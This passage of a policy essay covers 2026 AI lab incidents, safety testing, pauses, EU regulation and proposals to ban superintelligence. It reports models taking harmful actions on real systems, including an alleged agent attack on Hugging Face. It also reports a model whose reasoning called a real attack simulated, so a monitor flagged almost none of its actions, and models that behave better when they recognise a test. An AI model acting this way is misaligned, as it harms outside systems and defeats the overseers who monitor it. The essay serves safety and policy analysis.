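In October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

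The main lasting change is that OpenAI says it is cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. Staff must now pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The extra monitoring increases computing needs during development by about 20%, according to eWeek.

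The short pauses did not create a deadlock, because the companies could end them by improving containment and monitoring. The biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could end their pause in a similar way. But each AI company set its own conditions for ending its pause and decided when it had met them.

The hold on OpenAI's largest run is closer to a deadlock. Evidence from smaller runs can justify lifting it only if smaller models have the same faults as larger ones. Smaller runs will not reveal a serious fault that appears only at full scale, and OpenAI itself refers to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

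### What a simulation cannot show

To test whether newer models would repeat the summer's behaviour, Anthropic built simulations with some of the same features. In one capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did serious harm only when they had written in their reasoning that the situation was fake, which it was. They might have been equally reckless with a real company, or they might have stopped. Tests could also understate the danger, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

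The real incident provided better evidence than an entirely invented scenario, which would have left more doubt about whether Mythos 5 was reacting to an unconvincing simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the record of its attack and changed the clues it received. When the clues made it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

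Anthropic also used the records to test its monitors, which put no outside system at risk. One monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. Surrogate experiments can be improved this way only after someone notices what they left out.

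Limited use by staff can reveal other gaps in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who tried a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had not captured. The company suspended access, used the failures to design new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole task. It then restored limited access. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, but it may not be able to undo what the model has already done.

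Offline tests are still a good way to show that a model is dangerous. If the model can break into a well-built copy of a secure network, the company has enough reason to add safeguards. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the real internet has many targets and tools that the copy lacks. Companies therefore lose more evidence of safety than of danger when they disconnect a test from the internet.

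### Safeguards before proof

Some companies have written decision rules that link test results to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model. At "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

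In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking under the company's framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision under the framework, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. The thresholds make a bad result harder to ignore, but the company still judges its own model.

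Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a wide range of tests before release, but by May 2025 the company had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3, its next level of protection. Anthropic switched on the Level 3 safeguards anyway, as a "precautionary and provisional action". The safeguards made the model harder to steal and limited its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

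This precaution did not block the evidence needed to lift it, because Anthropic released the model and researchers could keep studying it while the safeguards were in place. The approach suits a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. It would be much less suitable for a model that anyone can download.

### Review at each stage

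OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely, and before public release it adds protection against misuse. This resembles the staged testing of crops or mosquitoes, except that the first stage may already be dangerous. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models not yet available to the public.

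OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings problems that are hard to anticipate.

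In 2025, Anthropic published an early argument of this type, claiming that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

A safety case can combine evidence about a model's abilities, its behaviour and the controls around it, so nobody has to run the most dangerous test. But the argument depends on its assumptions. A safety case for Anthropic's hacking tests in June 2026 would probably have relied on the assumption that the models could not reach the internet, and reviewers would have had to check this themselves to discover that it was false.

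Outside evaluators can make such checks. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the incidents. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

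These arrangements are voluntary, and a company could decline to renew them after a critical report. A public body with a legal right of access would be harder to exclude. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal tests?

The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by October the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in early December the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies and preparing formal investigations.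 Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has authority over the incidents, because they happened during tests.

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording partly supports this view. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model as well as from using it, and the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they never intended to test in the real world, and a court might have to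 decide whether their intent matters.

OpenAI applies the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", when the danger is that a model might evade oversight. If the exemption covers all other internal cases, regulators will depend on voluntary disclosure at the stage where the 2026 incidents occurred.

A narrow exemption could lead to a deadlock if regulators demanded proof of safety before they allowed a test. They could avoid this by regulating how companies run dangerous tests instead of which questions companies investigate. Regulators could reasonably require isolation, live monitoring and prompt reporting of incidents, because companies can meet these requirements without knowing a test's result beforehand.

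### Should anyone restrict this research?

One argument for restricting the research is that testers need dangerous material, such as models without their usual safeguards. A thief or a careless employee could cause harm with it, and people could learn from published results which methods work. Developers can reduce these risks by limiting access and withholding details. Hong and colleagues had specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security review their trial before publication, and Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

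The events of 2026 showed that accidents are a real risk. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, but isolation becomes harder as models improve. A model at Astra's level is good at finding unknown software flaws, and the software used to isolate it may have some. As with enhanced viruses, a more capable test subject could do more harm if it escaped.

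Critics can also argue that testing speeds up the progress it is meant to monitor. Developers can use a good test of hacking ability to see what to improve, and they can reuse its tasks for training. But companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' programming anyway, so banning hacking tests would probably remove the warning of dangerous abilities without slowing progress much. The objection is stronger for weapons skills, which few customers need. This is a reason to keep weapons tests small and leave the most sensitive ones to government specialists, as the United States does for nuclear weapons.

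An important difference from viruses is that an AI model exists whether or not anyone tests it. An enhanced virus cannot escape if nobody creates it, but a developer may release an untested model without knowing what it can do. Banning the tests would therefore reduce the danger only if the ban also covered training or release.

A limit on a single test method, such as giving models open access to the internet, is easier to justify when offline tests can answer most of the same questions. But customers will connect many of these models to the internet. Before they do, a company could let a few staff use its model on a short list of approved websites, with live monitoring and a published rule for when to stop.

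## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Banning dangerous tests would not stop companies from building dangerous models, so some campaigners want to ban building them. They mainly want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental task, until there is evidence that it will be safe. Nobody has built it yet. The campaigners' proposals differ in how much of the work that might produce this evidence they would also ban.

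### What would end each ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a critical commentary from Mindplex, points out that the leading companies carried on. The letter didn't require proof of safety before training resumed, so the pause could have become a deadlock only if someone had extended it on different terms.

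In the institute's statement of October 2025, the signatories call for a prohibition with no time limit on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. These are minimum conditions, and the signatories do not promise to lift the ban once both are met or say who would judge whether they are.

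Public buy-in is especially hard to judge. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". People who favour some regulation do not necessarily oppose superintelligence, so the buy-in a government finds could depend on the question it asks. India's moratorium on Bt brinjal has a similar problem, because lifting it depends on satisfying the public.

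The AI scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Drug regulators make a similar demand, but they let companies run trials. The signatories would prohibit the development of superintelligence itself. Companies could still build and test weaker systems, though they might not know at what point a system would count as superintelligence.

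Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop much earlier. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to advances in general AI, perhaps for decades. They suggest that leaders might lift it when:

- researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend);
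- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a vaguer condition. It would prohibit superintelligence until "the international community is confident" that people can control it.

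On 12 November 2026, four non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They also accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

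California nonprofits want a court order that would stop each company they sued from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of the suit, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The companies would also have to stop AI systems from independently running research towards more capable ones. Californian courts can change or end an injunction when the facts change materially. But to get this one changed or lifted, the companies might have to show that more capable systems had become safe to build, without having built any.

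Florida has asked for a narrower order. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, Stan reports in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). OpenAI could comply by accepting outside oversight, so the order would not create a deadlock. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

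| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months |
| Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | At a minimum, scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | A decision by the United States and China |
| Non-profits' lawsuit, 2026 | Systems more capable than each company's best | No condition reported |
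| Florida's request, 2026 | New OpenAI models without independent guardrails | Independent guardrails |

### What safety research the draft agreement allows

Scher and colleagues' draft text limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it beforehand, and developers may use only listed methods |
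| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden, with the same possible exception |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, so researchers could still attack them, measure their abilities and inspect their internal workings.

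Researchers could also retrain them on a modest scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A team could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion more tokens before needing approval, and on about 170 billion before reaching the ban. Experiments that deliberately give a model a fault, to see whether anyone can detect it, usually need far less training.

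The draft's rules on research are less clear. It restricts work that would significantly move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing needed to reach it. It also restricts work on better AI chips and training methods that could escape monitoring. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, and "prohibited" research. AI for a specific purpose, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

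Safety research has no general exemption. The technical body may make exceptions for "safety evaluations", but researchers would have to get one first. Most inspection and testing would probably fall outside the restrictions anyway. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next one.

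Another version of the treaty, written to accompany a 2025 book that warns of human extinction, would restrict more. Its *Article VIII* would cover any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. These restrictions could slow the search for a safer design. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 statement, told the Future of Life Institute that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If such a design lies outside machine learning, researchers would need official permission to look for it, or might not be allowed to look at all.

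### Who could lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, but the articles of their draft agreement include none of them. The agreement has no expiry date. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend it only if both agreed. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

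All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the council could change it. A country could leave after a year's notice but would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

No scientific finding would end the halt by itself. Either government could keep it in place even after every expert had changed their mind, and the two together could lift it without a consensus among experts. This is not strictly a deadlock, because the draft does not require evidence of safety to lift the halt. It could become one if the council adopted the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest.

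### The case that consensus could never come

Scientists who had to agree that superintelligence was safe would want evidence about superintelligence or something close to it. A ban with its limit set well below both would leave them only weaker systems to study. Even if those systems behaved well, a sceptic could object that a stronger one might not.

Scher and colleagues' own reasoning supports this objection. They write that far tougher alignment problems are "likely to appear only at advanced capability levels", where people could not recover from a failure. If so, a long record of solving today's problems would not show that anyone could solve the later ones. The halt would keep researchers from encountering those later problems, so they could not meet the condition for lifting it.

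The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a related point about AI safety in 2024, writing that it would have been difficult to make long-haul passenger jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. Engineers made jets safe largely by building and flying them, as Wildavsky's argument about trial and error would predict. But a jet crash killed the people on one aircraft and left others alive to study the wreckage, while a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave no one to learn from it.

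Mindplex objects that rivals such as China would continue after a Western ban, and that people need a good superintelligence to defend them against bad ones. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban in one country would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so they want a global agreement with inspections. Building a good superintelligence also faces the deadlock, because someone would have to know it was good before relying on it.

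Consensus also takes time. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence cites Svante Arrhenius, who first estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. AI changes much faster than the climate. In a randomised trial, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When researchers began to study tools from late 2025, participants were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed their tasks, and the experiment broke down.

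The essay concludes, fairly hopefully, that scientists could agree on enough facts about AI's risks to justify serious technical standards, partly because each new model gives them more to study. But it is much easier to agree that a technology is risky enough to regulate than to agree that it is safe. A ban would have mixed effects on both kinds of agreement, because researchers would have time to finish their studies but would have no new models to learn from.

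### What researchers can learn without building it

Supporters of a ban can answer that researchers still have much to learn from existing models. People can still get leading models to produce forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Scher and colleagues treat these as easier versions of the problems that superintelligence would pose. A developer that cannot solve them does not need a stronger model to test its methods.

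There is no strict deadlock while existing models can still provide much of the evidence needed to lift a ban. One could arise later if researchers solved the problems they can see and then needed a stronger model to find the next ones.

Researchers can also improve methods for inspecting a model's internals without larger training runs. They can test a method by planting a fault in an existing model and asking a separate team to find it. If the team keeps missing planted faults, nobody should trust its report that a stronger model has none. Finding them reliably is encouraging, although a fault that develops on its own in a stronger model may look different.

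Koh and Sanguanmoo note that going slowly lets people learn about a technology's harms and also reduce them, for example through new laws or safety research.

Another reply is that superintelligence can't be built as a trial to see whether it is safe, because nobody could withdraw it after a bad result. In Gans's model with irreversible adoption, the regulator should refuse when harm is likely enough, even though it then learns nothing. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction far too high, and on that view it is better to stay in a deadlock than to run the experiment that would resolve it.

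Some signatories would accept a ban of any length. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". Both prefer AI tools that people can control, so they would lose little if a ban blocked the evidence needed to lift it. The loss would matter more to Bengio, who hopes to advance safely towards superintelligence, and to anyone who expects it to cure diseases that narrower tools could not.

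### What a halt in 2023 would have cost

Since 2023, people have learned things that they could not have learned by studying GPT-4. GPT-4 could not work alone on a difficult task for many hours, so studying it could not reveal what a capable model does halfway through a long hacking exercise. Nor could it reveal that a model's written reasoning might mislead a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did when it described a real attack as simulated.

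People could learn other lessons without stronger models. Planned Obsolescence recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Those were mostly questions about what developers would do, and enthusiasts were connecting GPT-4 to the internet within weeks of its release.

The later knowledge came at some risk to outsiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The limited damage does not show that the risk was small, because nobody had measured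 the risk beforehand.

Much of this knowledge is also useful mainly because the models exist. If everyone had stopped at GPT-4, the only reason to know how to monitor Mythos 5 would have been to decide whether to build something like it. Stopping would also have denied people the benefits of newer models, which is probably a greater loss than the missing knowledge.

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have held back research far less than this comparison suggests. It would have delayed the discoveries by roughly six months, and researchers could have spent that time working on GPT-4. An indefinite ban would have prevented many of the discoveries. It is therefore reasonable to cite everything learned since 2023 against a ban with no way to resume, but not against the letter.

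### Does evidence from weaker models carry over?

Some properties of AI models change predictably with scale. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final training error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power GPT-4 used. But it could not predict every ability this way. On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

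Safety is harder to extrapolate because a stronger model may be better at recognising when it is being tested. If so, a test that finds no harmful behaviour becomes weaker evidence with each generation. Anthropic already has this difficulty in interpreting the lower rates of harm that its newer models show in simulations.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. If each generation of models counts as one trial, then after ten generations without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the risk from the next is about 26%. Bringing the limit below 10% would take 29 such generations. Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on every generation being equally risky, although each new one is more capable than the last.

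A method that had produced many correct forecasts, including some surprising ones, would justify more confidence than a series of models that merely seemed safe. To build such a record, researchers could study how a fault develops in models of several sizes, publish a forecast for a larger one and then test it. For example, Anthropic found that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehaviour. That finding would be more useful if someone could forecast how strong the effect would be in the next model.

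Researchers could do much of this under the draft agreement, using new models of up to 10²⁴ operations and existing models above that limit. They could not rule out a change that appears only in models larger than any they have. But they could find out whether their forecasts fail even within the permitted range, and such a failure would be a good reason not to go further.

### Scaling in steps

Developers could also increase training gradually and continue only if each model met criteria set in advance. Suppose that clear warning signs first appear in models trained with W operations, and that people lose control of models trained with L. If each step multiplies the computing by s, developers can be sure of seeing the warning first only if

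s ≤ L/W

If warnings appeared at 10²⁶ operations and loss of control at 10²⁷, tenfold steps would be small enough. A hundredfold step could go straight from a harmless model to an uncontrollable one. This is a reason to take small steps, but they might still fail, because nobody knows the real ratio or whether a clear warning would appear at all.

The amount of computing used is also an unreliable measure of how large a step is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's runs of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training.

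Algorithms can also improve in jumps. They estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. This is a reason to pace development by what models can do as well as by how much computing they use.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities too, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. A limit based on measured ability therefore applies only once a model exists, which may be too late if the model is dangerous before anyone releases it. Testing partway through training would help, and the draft agreement would let inspectors ask for copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the run if they found worrying behaviour.

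Current commitments are much weaker than a prohibition. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and use. The accord has no compulsory timetable and no penalties, so a company could continue despite an unfavorable result.

### A licensed research centre

Governments could instead forbid large training runs outside one or a few licensed centres. The draft agreement allows for this, because the technical body can authorise runs above the limit for safety evaluations. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues mention could serve the same purpose.

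Whether such a centre would break the deadlock depends on when it could start. If it had to wait until experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, it would start too late to supply the evidence. If it could build models slightly beyond the limit before then, it could use them to test forecasts made from weaker models. Its licence could state which forecasts had to prove correct before the next step and which results would end the programme.

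A centre's models might still escape, and the incidents of 2026 showed that experienced companies can be wrong about whether a test is isolated. The centre would also give great power to whoever ran it. Independent inspectors with the authority to stop a run would reduce both problems, as long as they did not depend on the centre for their jobs or information.

No series of tests on smaller models could prove that the last step to superintelligence was safe, so somebody would eventually have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would make that decision. Other countries would share the danger but have no vote, which is a good reason to keep the statement's demand for public buy-in even if scientists reach a consensus.
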